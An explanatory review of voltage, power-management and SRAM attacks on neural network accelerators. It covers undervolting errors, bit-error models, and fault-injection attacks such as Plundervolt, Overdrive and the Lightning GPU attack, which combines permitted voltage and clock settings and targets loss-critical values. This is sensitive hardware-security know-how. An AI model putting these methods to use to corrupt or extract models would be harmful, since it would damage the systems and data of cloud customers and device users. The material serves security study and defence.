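# Voltage, power-management and SRAM attacks on neural network accelerators

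## Voltage, power domains and on-chip memory in neural accelerators

A neural network accelerator is hardware built or adapted to run neural networks. The term covers dedicated chips such as Google's TPUs, graphics processors (GPUs), circuits loaded onto reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) and the matrix units inside some ordinary processors. Vendors often call dedicated chips neural processing units (NPUs). Accelerators spend most of their time multiplying and adding numbers, which uses a lot of electricity. To save power, designers lower the supply voltage and clock rate when the load allows, divide the chip into regions with separate supplies, switch off idle parts, and keep data in on-chip memory so that it travels less.

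The savings come with security risks. A circuit that gets too little voltage for its clock rate makes errors, and someone who controls the voltage can cause these errors deliberately, which is called fault injection. Power draw also varies with the workload, so anyone who can measure it learns something about the workload. A physical or timing effect that reveals private information in this way is called a side channel.

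### One layer, from DRAM and back

Verhelst, Benini and Verma (2025), in *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?*, describe a layout that nearly all accelerators share. Each processing element in a regular grid performs multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), which multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Registers and one or more levels of fast on-chip memory, called SRAM (static random-access memory), feed the grid. DRAM, which is larger, slower and usually on a separate chip, backs the SRAM.

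In a network quantised to 8 bits, the weights and activations (the values passed between layers) are 8-bit integers instead of floating-point numbers. *ReGate* (Xue and Huang, 2025) describes how data move through a TPU-style chip. For each layer, a direct memory access engine copies the weights from DRAM into SRAM, which is a scratchpad, meaning that software fixes in advance which data go where, with no cache logic at run time. The weights then move into the systolic array, a grid 128 elements wide in the TPU generations from 2017 to 2023, where each element keeps one weight in a register. The inputs then pass through the array diagonally. Each element multiplies the arriving input by its own weight, adds the product to the partial sum from its neighbour and passes the sum on.

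*APSQ* (2025) explains that the product of two 8-bit integers takes up to 16 bits. A sum of many products can need more, so partial sums are wider than the inputs. Once a sum is complete, a vector unit applies the activation function (often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero). The chip then rounds the result back to 8 bits and stores it in SRAM for the next layer. If the SRAM has no room, the chip writes the output to DRAM and has to read it back later. If a layer is too big for the SRAM, the chip processes it one block, or tile, at a time.

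For many workloads, moving data takes more energy than the arithmetic. Verhelst and colleagues compute the energy of a task as the number of operations times the energy per operation, plus, for each level of memory, the number of bytes accessed times the energy per byte. In their illustrative example, an operation takes 0.5 picojoules, accessing a byte in the middle level of memory takes 3, and accessing a byte in the outermost level, normally the DRAM, takes 100.

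Those values are enough to estimate the energy use of a small layer. A fully connected layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about 1.05 million weights, which take up 1.05 megabytes at 8 bits each. Processing one input vector takes about 2.1 million operations, counting a MAC as two. The arithmetic uses about 1 microjoule, and fetching the weights from DRAM uses about 105. If the chip processes 256 input vectors while the weights stay in on-chip memory, the arithmetic energy rises to about 268 microjoules, but the DRAM energy, including inputs and outputs, rises only to about 157 because the chip fetches each weight once.

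Older measurements show the same pattern. On a 65-nanometre process, one DRAM access used about as much energy as 200 MACs, and one SRAM access about as much as 6, according to figures cited in *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025). In shallow convolutional networks of up to four or five layers, however, arithmetic dominates energy use because the data typically fit on the chip, according to the same paper. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that language models with long contexts tend to shift energy use back to DRAM because of the attention data they store for earlier text.

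Designers respond by adding more SRAM. In the specifications that Xue and Huang derive from Google's chips, on-chip SRAM grows from 32 megabytes in the 2017 generation to 128 megabytes in the 2020 generation. The weights, inputs and intermediate results that an attacker might want nearly all pass through this memory at some point.

### What voltage does to power

Every time a signal on a chip switches, the circuit charges or discharges a small capacitance. The power spent on this is dynamic power, and it follows

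P ∝ C · V² · f

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. Because the voltage enters squared, small reductions count. Lower it by 10% at the same clock, and dynamic power falls to 0.9² = 0.81 of what it was, a cut of 19%.

If the clock is also slowed by 10%, dynamic power falls by 27%, since 0.9³ is about 0.73. But the computation takes about 11% longer, so dynamic energy per inference falls by the same 19% as before. A slower clock saves dynamic energy per inference only by letting the circuit run at a lower voltage.

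The formula that guides energy savings also describes a side channel, because only the capacitance that switches contributes to dynamic power, and how much switches depends on the data. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a survey led from MIT (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), gives this dependence as the reason an observer can infer the data inside a chip from its power consumption.

Chips also use static power, which leaks through transistors whether or not they switch. Xue and Huang estimate that it accounts for 30% to 72% of the energy used by a busy TPU-style chip, depending on the workload and chip generation, with SRAM responsible for roughly a fifth of the static part. Assuming chips work 60% of the time, a further 17% to 32% of total energy went to chips that were powered on but idle. These figures come from a production-grade simulator validated against real chips. Lowering the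 voltage reduces leakage and cutting the supply nearly eliminates it, but lowering the clock has no effect on it.

### The margin, and the path from driver to regulator

As supply voltage falls, logic gates slow down until signals arrive too late for the clock, and SRAM cells begin to return wrong bits. A circuit's Vmin is the lowest supply voltage at which it works without measured errors. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), for example, reports measurements from 32 small SRAM arrays on a 14-nanometre accelerator chip and defines Vmin as the lowest voltage at which no cell fails.

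The minimum stable voltage (Vmin) varies between chips and with temperature, and the supply voltage fluctuates, so manufacturers specify an operating voltage some way above Vmin. Undervolting, which means running a circuit below the voltage specified for its clock rate, reduces this margin. Engineers do it to save energy, and attackers do it to cause faults. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) models the likelihood of faults in a GPU as growing exponentially as the margin shrinks. On that model, a modest reduction in voltage may have no visible effect while a slightly larger one ruins the computation.

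In normal operation the chip moves between matched settings of voltage and frequency. This is dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, or DVFS. NVIDIA's *Power and Performance* guide for its IGX Thor boards, which are computers for industrial and medical use, documents the path:

1. A governor, a piece of software in the operating system, estimates how busy the GPU or processor is and picks a clock rate.
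2. A kernel driver sends the request to a separate power-management processor, the BPMP, which runs its own firmware.
3. The firmware sets the clock and moves the output of the voltage regulator up or down to suit.

Voltage has to rise before the clock does and fall after it, or the circuit briefly runs too fast for its supply. On IGX Thor, the kernel drivers have no direct access to the regulators. NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin Nano Series, Jetson Orin NX Series, and Jetson AGX Orin* guide describes a similar arrangement on other edge computers, where each significant clock domain has a dedicated clock generator and the firmware directly controls four core supply rails. Thermal management can override the governor by lowering the clock, and so can the hardware, which throttles the processor and the GPU without waiting for software if the current exceeds a limit. The power monitors used for this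 protection also supply readings to software. Such reports of power, temperature and clock rate are called telemetry.

The security of this path depends on who can write to each stage of it. According to *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026), owners of AMD and NVIDIA GPUs can normally choose a frequency within set bounds but not a voltage, which the hardware lowers along with the frequency. That barrier was not always reliable. In *Lightning*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) found that host software could drive the voltage of the NVIDIA GPUs they examined very low, and that the clock generator would accept excessive settings. Where firmware alone controls the regulator, as on the newer boards, an attacker who controls the operating system faces one more obstacle, provided the firmware is sound and refuses bad combinations of voltage and frequency.

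How phones manage NPU voltage and frequency is less settled. Each operating point of the NPU studied in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) combines a core voltage level with a bus voltage level, and the vendor's power policy prevented the researchers from holding some frequencies fixed. *EnerInfer* (2026) describes NPU frequency scaling as often static or manual, and says that a language model keeps an NPU at its maximum frequency by default because the load is continuous. On such a device, DVFS rarely changes the voltage or frequency during inference, even though the chip supports it.

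### Separate supplies and idle units

Logic and SRAM have different minimum operating voltages (Vmin). If they share a supply, the part with the higher Vmin, often the SRAM, determines how low the whole chip's voltage can go. *MATIC* (2017) compared shared and separate supplies on a small accelerator. With a shared supply, the baseline design could not lower its logic voltage because SRAM reads would have become unstable. With separate supplies, the logic could run at its most energy-efficient voltage while the SRAM stayed at its nominal voltage.

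This is the main reason for power domains, regions of a chip whose supply the system can set or switch separately from the rest. *Always-On 674uW @ 4GOP/s Error Resilient Binary Neural Networks* (2020) describes Quentin, a 22-nanometre chip for battery-powered sensors. Quentin goes further, with independent supplies for the logic, the SRAM cells and the circuits around those cells. Its SRAM showed appreciable errors at 0.575 volts. The chip also has a bulkier memory built from ordinary logic cells, which ran without errors at 0.42 volts.

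Dual-supply SRAM remains in use at the most advanced process nodes. Material from the VLSI Symposium (2026) describes a 2-nanometre TSMC design with one voltage for the memory cells and another for the rest of the chip. *Designing Edge AI SoCs at Near-Threshold*, a page from Synopsys, which sells memory designs, cites a 3-nanometre design that runs on 380 and 540 millivolts.

Separate voltage domains need level-shifting circuits for signals that cross between them, and moving a region from one supply rail to another takes time and energy. For a 40-nanometre edge accelerator, *PowerFlow-DNN* (2026) assumes 15 nanoseconds and about 1 nanojoule per rail switch, based on circuit models rather than a finished chip. Separate domains also create a security risk, because an SRAM with its own supply can stay powered while the rest of the chip is off. Lee and colleagues cite an attack on general-purpose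 processors that used this separation to preserve and read out memory contents, and they expect the method could carry over to accelerators.

Power gating goes further by cutting the supply to an idle unit and restoring it when the unit has work again. Xue and Huang distinguish two forms. A full power-off uses a transistor to disconnect the unit from its supply or ground, which stops nearly all leakage but loses any data stored in the unit. Sleep mode lowers the voltage to a level at which memory cells still hold their data, but it leaks more than a full power-off. Arithmetic units can be fully powered off, but memory can be only if its contents are no longer needed.

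Switching a unit off and on uses energy, so power gating saves energy only when the idle period exceeds a break-even time. In the 7-nanometre circuits that Xue and Huang synthesised, the break-even time was 32 clock cycles for a vector unit and 469 for a whole systolic array. For a 4-kilobyte block of SRAM, it was 41 cycles in sleep mode and 82 when fully powered off. Neural networks suit the technique because their schedules are predictable. The compiler can determine when units will be idle and insert instructions that switch them off for exactly that long. In simulation, the complete design saved 15.5% of chip energy on average, with a slowdown below 0.5%.

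Xue and Huang present the design as adding something current NPUs lack, so fine-grained gating of this kind is still mostly a proposal. Some products already use coarser gating. According to NVIDIA, the GPU on IGX Thor can be powered off completely when idle, but it then takes longer to start. In both cases, the on-off pattern depends on what the chip is running, and the wake-up delay can reveal that pattern to others.

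### Three attackers and three goals

An attacker with physical access to a device can probe its supply line, record its electromagnetic emissions with an antenna, or disturb its voltage and clock directly. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) identifies edge devices, such as smart cameras, drones, vehicles and sensors, as the ones exposed to these attacks, because strangers can reach them and they often have little protection against tampering.

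An attacker with privileged software controls the operating system or the hypervisor, the program that runs a cloud server's virtual machines. This attacker may be a dishonest cloud operator or a customer who has broken out of a virtual machine. Lee and colleagues note that someone with full rights on the host can potentially take the data there without touching the accelerator, so a voltage attack may be unnecessary. Voltage attacks become relevant when isolation blocks direct access to the data. In the scenario of Qiu and colleagues, the hypervisor cannot read the memory of the virtual machine or its GPU, but it still controls the drivers, including those that manage power.

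A co-tenant is another user whose program or circuit runs on the same physical device as the victim's. Co-tenants have no special rights, but they share hardware with the victim, such as a cache, a scheduler or a power supply. On an FPGA that hosts several customers, a co-tenant can load a circuit that senses or disturbs the supply voltage from inside the chip, so an attack that once required laboratory equipment needs only a rented share of the device.

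The goals follow the standard division of computer security into confidentiality, integrity and availability.

- **Stealing data.** The target may be a user's input, such as a medical image, or the model itself, whose architecture and weights can be expensive to develop.
- **Corrupting results.** The attacker makes the network less accurate in general, or pushes it towards one particular wrong answer.
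- **Denying service.** The accelerator slows down or stops. Lee and colleagues give autonomous driving as a case where a late decision can do real harm.

Fault injection can corrupt a network's results, but an attacker who knows the architecture can also use it to recover weights by comparing correct outputs with faulty ones. Mohammadi and colleagues describe passive attacks, which only observe, as hard to notice, whereas active interference often leaves traces.

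### How accelerators differ from cryptographic chips

Most of these techniques come from research on cryptographic hardware, where the usual aim is to extract a secret key. Lee and colleagues identify five ways in which accelerators differ from cryptographic hardware as targets, most of which make attacks harder.

The MIT-led survey describes accelerators as running on fixed schedules. Their instructions generally contain no data-dependent branches, and a dedicated circuit can complete an operation such as ReLU in the same number of cycles whatever the value. On such hardware, timing reveals only coarse facts, such as how long a layer took. Mohammadi and colleagues instead describe the workloads as dynamic and irregular, with varying input sizes, mixed precision and compiler optimisations that add noise to measurements. Much of the disagreement is probably due to hardware, since the MIT-led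 survey covers dedicated inference chips, while Mohammadi and colleagues include CPUs and GPUs. Neither description is safe to generalise. Some designs skip multiplications by zero to save work, and Mohammadi and colleagues report a timing attack on that optimisation. Even when the schedule is perfectly regular, the pattern of DRAM accesses shows where one layer ends and the next begins.

Parallelism makes it hard to isolate a single multiplication in a power measurement. The 16,384 elements of a 128-by-128 array can all work on different numbers at once, and a probe on the supply line records their combined power draw. The task is even harder if the attacker does not know how the chip schedules its operations.

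The secret is also far larger than a cryptographic key, which has 128 or 256 bits. The small layer described above holds over 8 million bits of weights, and large models have billions of parameters. Full recovery is seldom practical, so many attacks target less information, such as the model's architecture or the class it assigned to an input. Leaking even this can be damaging, for example when the class is a patient's diagnosis.

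Neural networks generally tolerate random noise well, whereas one flipped bit in a cryptographic key affects every operation that uses the key. Networks tolerate chosen errors far less well than random ones, so an attacker who injects faults into an accelerator does best to work out beforehand which faults would do the most damage. Even one flipped bit can ruin the output if it is the top exponent bit of a floating-point weight, because the flip can change the weight's value enormously.

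The last difference is what the attacker must already know. Ciphers such as AES are public standards, so an attacker with known inputs can calculate what the chip should be doing and compare that with the measurements. Networks vary in architecture, numerical precision and sparsity, and an outsider must work these out before attacking the weights. Some fault attacks require the complete model, including its weights. These requirements do little to protect a service that runs a publicly released model or a lightly modified copy of one. Even a private model may be exposed in stages, since Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker can first recover the architecture through one side channel and then use it to attack the parameters.

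## How low voltage corrupts data in on-chip SRAM

Accelerator memories usually store each bit in a cell of six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and each inverter's output feeds the other's input. This loop has two stable states, one for each value of the bit. In either state, one inverter's output is at a high voltage and the other's is at a low one. When a control wire called the word line switches on the remaining two transistors, they connect these outputs to a pair of wires, the bit lines, through which the chip reads and writes the cell.

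### How a cell fails

To read a cell, the chip charges both bit lines and switches on the word line. The side of the cell that holds a 0 then drains its bit line. When the voltages on the two lines differ by enough, 250 millivolts in an example from *OpenYield* (2025), a sense amplifier converts the difference into a 0 or a 1. At a low supply voltage, the cell drains its bit line slowly, so the amplifier may fire before the difference is large enough and return the wrong value. A slower clock prevents this access-time failure, which does not change the stored bit.

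Reading a cell at low voltage can also flip the stored bit. The charged bit line pushes up the voltage of the node that holds the 0, and one of the cell's transistors has to hold that node down. If the transistor is too weak at the reduced voltage, the node rises until the opposite inverter switches and the cell flips. According to *MATIC*, the flipped cell keeps returning the same wrong bit on later reads.

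Writing requires the opposite balance of strength. An access transistor has to pull the high node down while a transistor inside the cell pulls it up, so designers make the pull-up transistor weak. At low voltage the write may not finish before the word line switches off, and the old bit remains. Finally, an idle cell loses its bit if the supply drops too low to sustain the loop, so the sleep modes described earlier have to stay above that level.

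These failures begin at different voltages. *A Timing Yield Model for SRAM Cells in Sub/Near-threshold Voltages* (2022) compared them in simulations of 28-nanometre cells. Bit flips during reads were several orders of magnitude rarer than access-time failures. Write failures became much more likely below 25°C, and in the harshest conditions every write failed, while idle cells kept their data. A memory can therefore keep its data at a voltage where accessing it would cause errors.

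Manufacturing makes identically designed cells slightly different from one another. Dense memories use very small transistors, which *Variability-Aware Noise-Induced Dynamic Instability of Ultra-Low-Voltage SRAM Bitcells* (2024) describes as more sensitive to process variation and electrical noise. A mismatch between the two halves of a cell gives it what *MATIC* calls a preferred state, and a read at low voltage tends to push the cell into that state. A cell that already holds its preferred value keeps it, so the same weak cell can corrupt one set of weights but not another.

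*A 65-nm Reliable 6T CMOS SRAM Cell with Minimum Size Transistors* (2024) reports measurements of read margin, a cell's reserve against flipping during a read, from a 16-kilobit test chip. The margin averaged 451 millivolts, with a standard deviation of 48 millivolts. A cell with no margin would lie more than nine standard deviations below the average, which gives a probability of about 2 in 10²¹. Lowering the cell's own supply by 10% raised that estimate to about 2 in 10¹², a billion times higher. Both probabilities are extrapolated from a fitted bell curve, because the chip has too few cells to observe such rare events. Error rates climb steeply because lowering the voltage moves the whole distribution towards zero margin, which the weakest cells reach first.

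### The 14-nanometre measurements

The best-known error rates for an accelerator's memory come from a 14-nanometre chip that Nandhini Chandramoorthy of IBM and colleagues described in a 2019 paper. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the measurements, which cover 32 arrays of 512 by 64 bits, or about 1.05 million cells. A cell counted as failing if it returned the opposite of the bit written to it, so the figures combine read and write failures. The bit error rate is the fraction of cells that failed, averaged over the arrays.

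Below Vmin, the bit error rate rises exponentially as voltage falls, so each equal step down multiplies the errors by roughly the same factor. At a bit error rate of 1%, about 10,500 of the cells would be wrong, and each memory access would use roughly 30% less energy than at Vmin. The error rates were measured, but the energy figure comes from circuit simulation.

A cell that fails at one voltage usually fails at lower ones too, so the cells that fail after a small voltage reduction are largely a subset of those that fail after a larger one. The locations of faulty cells differ between arrays and between chips, so a map of one chip's faulty cells is of little use for predicting another's. Finding exactly which bits will fail requires measuring each array at each voltage.

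### The random bit error model

Stutz and colleagues turn these observations into a simple model. Every bit of every weight has the same probability p of flipping, independently of the others. To simulate this, they draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each bit and flip the bit if the number is at most p. Keeping the same random numbers while raising p reproduces the nested pattern, because every bit that flipped at a lower p flips again. Their main test network had about 5.5 million weights of 8 bits each, so a rate of 1% meant around 440,000 flipped bits.

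The random-flip model takes little compute and needs no access to a chip, which helps explain its popularity. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) still assumes random flips at rates of up to 10%, based on earlier SRAM measurements. *ReSpawn* (2021) justifies using uniformly random faults by arguing that they are very similar to those of real SRAM at reduced voltage.

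Whether that holds depends on the chip. Stutz and colleagues profiled three chips. The first matched the model well, with scattered errors and almost equal numbers of flips in each direction. On the second, errors lined up along columns, and flips from 0 to 1 were at least three times as common as flips from 1 to 0. The third had a similar bias in direction.

Bad columns matter because each column holds the same bit position of one weight in every row. The second chip's error map has 8,192 rows of 128 bits, enough for sixteen 8-bit weights per row. If a bad column holds the most significant bit, thousands of weights can have the largest error a single bit flip can cause. In the random model, only one flip in eight hits the most significant bit.

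The average bit error rate is a poor guide to how much accuracy a network loses unless the error pattern is also known. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* trained a network to tolerate random errors, then tested it with error patterns from two chips. The network misclassified 9.4% of images with the first chip's pattern at a bit error rate of about 2.75%, and 9.0% with the second chip's pattern at a rate of only 1.08%.

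The model also assumes that a faulty cell is wrong on every access. Stutz and colleagues describe most errors as persistent in this sense, but by their own statistics, about 45% of errors are persistent on the first chip and between 7% and 35% on the other two. They present the assumption as a worst case, which is correct for the average number of errors. However, it doesn't account for two runs on the same chip at the same voltage, which may have errors in different places.

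### Clustered faults and the MoRS model

Yüksel, Salami and colleagues make a stronger case against random placement in *MoRS* (2021). They used published fault maps of 28-nanometre FPGAs, whose on-chip memory consists of blocks with 1,024 rows of 16 bits. On one board, the memory worked without errors down to 0.6 volts, and the device stopped operating below 0.54 volts. At 0.54 volts, 23,706 bits (0.07% of the total) were faulty.

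Only 10.2% of the board's 2,060 blocks contained any faults, and those blocks averaged more than 100 each. If the same total number of faults had been spread uniformly at random, each block would have averaged between 11 and 12, and only about one block in 100,000 would have had none. Within the affected blocks, faulty rows often had two bad cells, most commonly 8 cells apart. When a row holds two 8-bit weights side by side, two faults at that distance affect the same bit position in both.

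MoRS generates artificial fault maps with these properties. It picks which blocks are faulty, places faults in their rows according to the measured counts and distances, and compares the resulting columns with the real ones. If the similarity is 80% or less, it discards the block and tries again. Yüksel and colleagues built the model on about 2,000 memory blocks and tested it on about 950 others, using two small image classifiers. The classifiers' accuracy with MoRS fault maps was always within 6.2 percentage points of their accuracy with real ones. A random model with the correct number of faults and faulty blocks was off by up to 23.2 points, so its error came from where it placed the faults inside each block.

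This evidence comes from FPGA memory, and a dedicated accelerator may behave more like the first of the 14-nanometre chips. Assuming that errors are random is therefore a fair first estimate for an unknown chip, but it can be far too optimistic.

### What one flipped bit does

Take a weight of 0.1 in a layer whose weights range from −1 to 1. An 8-bit format with symmetric scaling divides the weight by a step of 1/127 and keeps the nearest whole number. Here 0.1 × 127 = 12.7, so the memory holds 13, or 00001101 in binary. (Some software drops the fraction instead of rounding and would store 12.)

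In two's complement, the usual code for signed integers, the top bit counts as −128 and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The two extreme cases are:

- **Top bit flipped:** 13 becomes 13 − 128 = −115, which the chip interprets as −115/127, about −0.91. A small positive weight has become a large negative one.
- **Lowest bit flipped:** 13 becomes 12, or about 0.094. The weight has changed by less than 0.01.

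An error in the top bit is 128 times larger than one in the lowest bit. If all eight positions are equally likely to flip, the top bit accounts for about half of the total change on average. At a bit error rate of 1%, about 55,000 of the 5.5 million weights in the test network would have a flipped top bit. Stutz and colleagues found that the resulting disturbance was slightly stronger than the weights themselves. Rounding to 8 bits, by contrast, adds almost no noise.

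The size of these errors also depends on the range the number format has to cover. If the whole network shares one range, a single unusually large weight can widen it, and a flipped top bit then causes a larger error in any small weight. Stutz and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With a single range for the whole network, a bit error rate of 0.05% raised the share of misclassified images to 86%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. With a separate range for each layer, it was 5.5%. Without bit errors, the two versions were almost equally accurate.

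The range of the number format probably also explains one of the worst results in *MoRS*. An 8-bit version of LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, fell from 83% accuracy to 14% at the lowest voltage, although only about 0.07% of the board's bits were faulty. Its format used four bits for the whole-number part of each weight, so flipping the top bit changed a weight by 8. A 4-bit version with a narrower range fell only from 75% to 62%. Faults also tended to occur in the first cells of a row, and networks that stored their most significant bits there lost more accuracy.

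### Weights, inputs and activations

The same memory also holds inputs and activations, and errors in these can do as much harm as errors in weights. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* compares all three kinds of error on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained the network with a limit on the size of its weights, which makes it more tolerant of weight errors. Without bit errors, it misclassified about 5% of images. An ordinary 8-bit network, which misclassified 4.4% without bit errors, better shows the effect of weight errors when training doesn't include this limit.

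| Where the errors occur | Images misclassified at a bit error rate of 0.1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, ordinary network | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Weights, limited during training | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Inputs, same limited network | 10.8% | 22.8% |
| Activations, same limited network | 7.4% | 21.6% |

Limiting the weights removes most of the damage from weight errors at 0.5%, but it does not protect the other data nearly as well. Input errors at a rate of only 0.1% roughly doubled the number of mistakes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, or 24,576 bits, so this rate flips about 25 bits per image. Perhaps three of those are top bits, each of which changes a value by half its range.

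Activations are vulnerable for a different reason, which is that errors accumulate from one layer to the next. The chip repeatedly writes activations back to memory as it works through the network, and the simulation injected new errors after every block of layers. The result assumes this data flow. An accelerator that passes activations directly between layers would expose them to memory errors less often.

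In *Shift-and-Safe*, Toca-Díaz, Gran Tejero and Valero (2024) of the University of Zaragoza studied activation memory at even lower voltages. They simulated an accelerator with 16-bit activations, running six common image networks on microscope images of colorectal cancer tissue. Their fault maps came from MoRS, with a Vmin of 0.6 volts. At 0.54 volts, 1.11% of the stored activations contained at least one faulty bit. The share rose to 6.87% at 0.53 volts, 23.8% at 0.52 and 55.9% at 0.51. Only the figure for 0.54 volts is based on hardware measurements, because the FPGA stopped working below that level and the researchers had to extrapolate.

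They sorted the faulty activations by whether the fault lay in the upper byte, the lower byte or both. Upper and lower faults were about equally common, but those in the upper byte caused most of the damage. This is because the largest bit below the sign is needed only for rare outliers. It was 0 in 99.996% of activations in these networks, and flipping it to 1 turns an ordinary value into one of the largest in its layer. Such errors would be especially common on chips where most flips go from 0 to 1.

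To separate the effects, Toca-Díaz and colleagues applied an earlier repair scheme. It reverses the bit order of activations with faults in the upper byte, which moves the faults to the lower byte, and keeps clean copies of some activations with faults in both bytes. At 0.53 volts, only 0.24% of activations had faults in both bytes, yet the ones the scheme had no room to copy reduced average accuracy by 34%. Faults confined to the lower byte reduced it by only 1% at that voltage, but by 27% at 0.52 volts, where they affected nearly a quarter of all activations.

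Toca-Díaz, Gran Tejero and Valero simulated four of the networks in a shorter study, *Ensuring the Accuracy of CNN Accelerators Supplied at Ultra-Low Voltage*. Without any repair, most of the four did no better than guessing at 0.53 volts, only 70 millivolts below the point where the memory was free of errors. Their repair technique, Shift-and-Safe, restored the original accuracy in the same simulations.

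### Newer processes

Recent chip announcements give some information about Vmin but much less about what happens below it. VLSI Symposium material on the 2-nanometre TSMC memory with separate supplies includes a measured distribution of Vmin and a plot of which combinations of the two voltages work. The VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) describes an improved version of Intel's 18A process as having "matched SRAM Vmin" but gives no voltage. A 3-nanometre TSMC test chip that computes inside its memory delivered results at 0.5 volts, according to the VLSI Symposium programme (2025), which gives no error rate.

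LaPedus reports in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that TSMC's 2-nanometre transistors have a better ratio of on-current to off-current, and that the company used this improvement to attach more cells to each bit line, raising density by about 10%. Because part of the improvement went into density, a newer process doesn't automatically bring a wider voltage margin.

Researchers who need error rates still rely on older silicon or on simulation. The 2026 work on binary transformers bases its main estimate on a 28-nanometre memory, where accepting a bit error rate of 1% saved about 72% of dynamic power and 47% of static power. *Energy Efficient Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (2026), a study of hardware for wireless networks, simulated a six-transistor cell and found error rates of about 1.5% at 0.8 volts and 0.25% at 1.0. The 28-nanometre FPGA memories in *MoRS*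 had no errors at either voltage, so an error curve from one process or simulation can't replace measurements of another process.

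## Fault attacks through voltage and frequency settings

Low voltage causes errors in a chip's arithmetic as well as its memory. On some chips, software can set both the voltage and the clock, so an attacker can cause these errors without touching the hardware.

### Timing violations

A signal leaves one register, passes through a chain of logic gates and must reach the next register before the clock edge at which that register captures it. If the signal arrives late, which is called a timing violation, the register may capture an old value, or catch the signal between 0 and 1 and settle to either value. Any wrong value then feeds into the next step of the computation.

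A standard approximation relates a gate's delay to its supply voltage:

delay ∝ V / (V − Vth)^α

Here V is the supply voltage, Vth is the threshold voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct, and α describes how steeply the transistor's current rises above that threshold.

With α = 1.3 and a threshold of 0.3 volts, the formula gives about 1.97 at 0.8 volts and about 2.30 at 0.7 volts, so signals take about 17% longer at the lower voltage. A path that took 90% of the clock period at 0.8 volts now takes 105% and misses the clock edge, while one that took 80% now takes 94% and still works. The slowdown grows as the voltage nears the threshold. Going from 0.7 to 0.6 volts adds another 25% to the delay, which makes even a path that took 70% of the period at 0.8 volts too slow.

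A faster clock causes the same failure by shortening the period. At 0.8 volts, the path that used 90% of the period fails once the clock runs more than about 11% faster. *SoK*, an introduction to fault injection by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), cites experiments in which clock glitches and voltage glitches (brief disturbances) produced identical faults. Even a brief rise in voltage can cause errors, because the supply then oscillates and dips below its normal level.

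Changing the supply voltage affects everything on that supply, so it is hard to aim at one operation. A clock glitch has more predictable effects, but the attacker needs access to the circuit that distributes the clock. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) therefore describes clock glitching as harder to deploy.

### From processors to GPUs

CLKSCREW (2017), an early attack of this kind on ordinary processors, used software to overclock an Arm chip until code inside TrustZone made errors. TrustZone is a protected area for sensitive programs that is meant to be isolated from the main operating system. VoltJockey (2019) attacked Arm processors by changing the voltage instead. Plundervolt (2020) and two other attacks did the same on Intel processors, whose SGX feature keeps a program's data in an enclave that the operating system cannot read. Qiu and colleagues explain that these attacks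 used the chips' own power-management interfaces and needed no extra hardware. The operating system could not access the protected data directly, but it could still control the voltage or clock of the circuits processing that data.

Overdrive (2020) brought the method to GPUs. Wang and Oswald (2024) explain in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* that software on the host processor set combinations of voltage and frequency outside the GPU's specification, which caused random faults while the GPU was computing. The Overdrive team first attacked AES encryption on an AMD GPU. They later improved the timing and made an image classifier give wrong answers.

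Because neural networks tolerate random errors better than encryption does, an attacker gains little by simply making the chip unreliable.

### Lightning

The Lightning attack of Qiu and colleagues, first released as a preprint in December 2021, tries to overcome this tolerance. The attacker is the untrusted hypervisor described earlier, which controls the GPU's power settings but cannot read the customer's data. The researchers assume that the hardware is genuine, but not that it is free of faults. The attack needs no software vulnerability or altered input.

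The attack can also stay within the permitted range. A GPU may accept a range of voltages and a range of frequencies without checking that the chosen combination is safe. Suppose that, in the example above, the manufacturer pairs 0.8 volts with the full clock rate and 0.7 volts with a clock 10% slower. The critical path uses 90% of the clock period in the first setting and about 95% in the second, so both are safe. If an attacker combines 0.7 volts with the full clock rate, both values are permitted, but the path needs 105% of the period. Qiu and colleagues point out that using permitted values also makes the attack harder to notice.

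The researchers first induced faults at random on one GPU, which reduced the accuracy of four image classifiers by only 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points. They then looked for the intermediate values whose corruption would do the most damage. For each value, they calculated how much flipping each bit would increase the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. They averaged the increases over all the bits because a voltage change cannot reliably target a single bit. In the hardware experiments, they targeted ten values per inference.

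Changing only the voltage or only the clock often made the GPU crash or stop responding, while changing both together produced usable faults much more often. The attack ranked values either for a particular input or over a whole data set. Ranking over a data set meant the attacker did not have to know what the network was processing. An automated search then adjusted the disturbances and kept the variants that reduced accuracy most.

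The table compares random and aimed faults on a GeForce GTX 1650, the GPU used for both tests. Losses are in percentage points. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, and the Yale set contains 165 photographs of 15 people's faces.

| Network and data | Accuracy without faults | Loss from random faults | Loss from faults aimed for each input | Loss from faults aimed for the whole data set |
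|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 98.2% | 4.2 | 78.3 | 71.9 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 98.7% | 1.9 | 72.4 | 64.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 3.5 | 66.5 | 61.6 |
| MobileNet, Yale faces | 98.8% | 6.8 | 72.7 | 63.0 |

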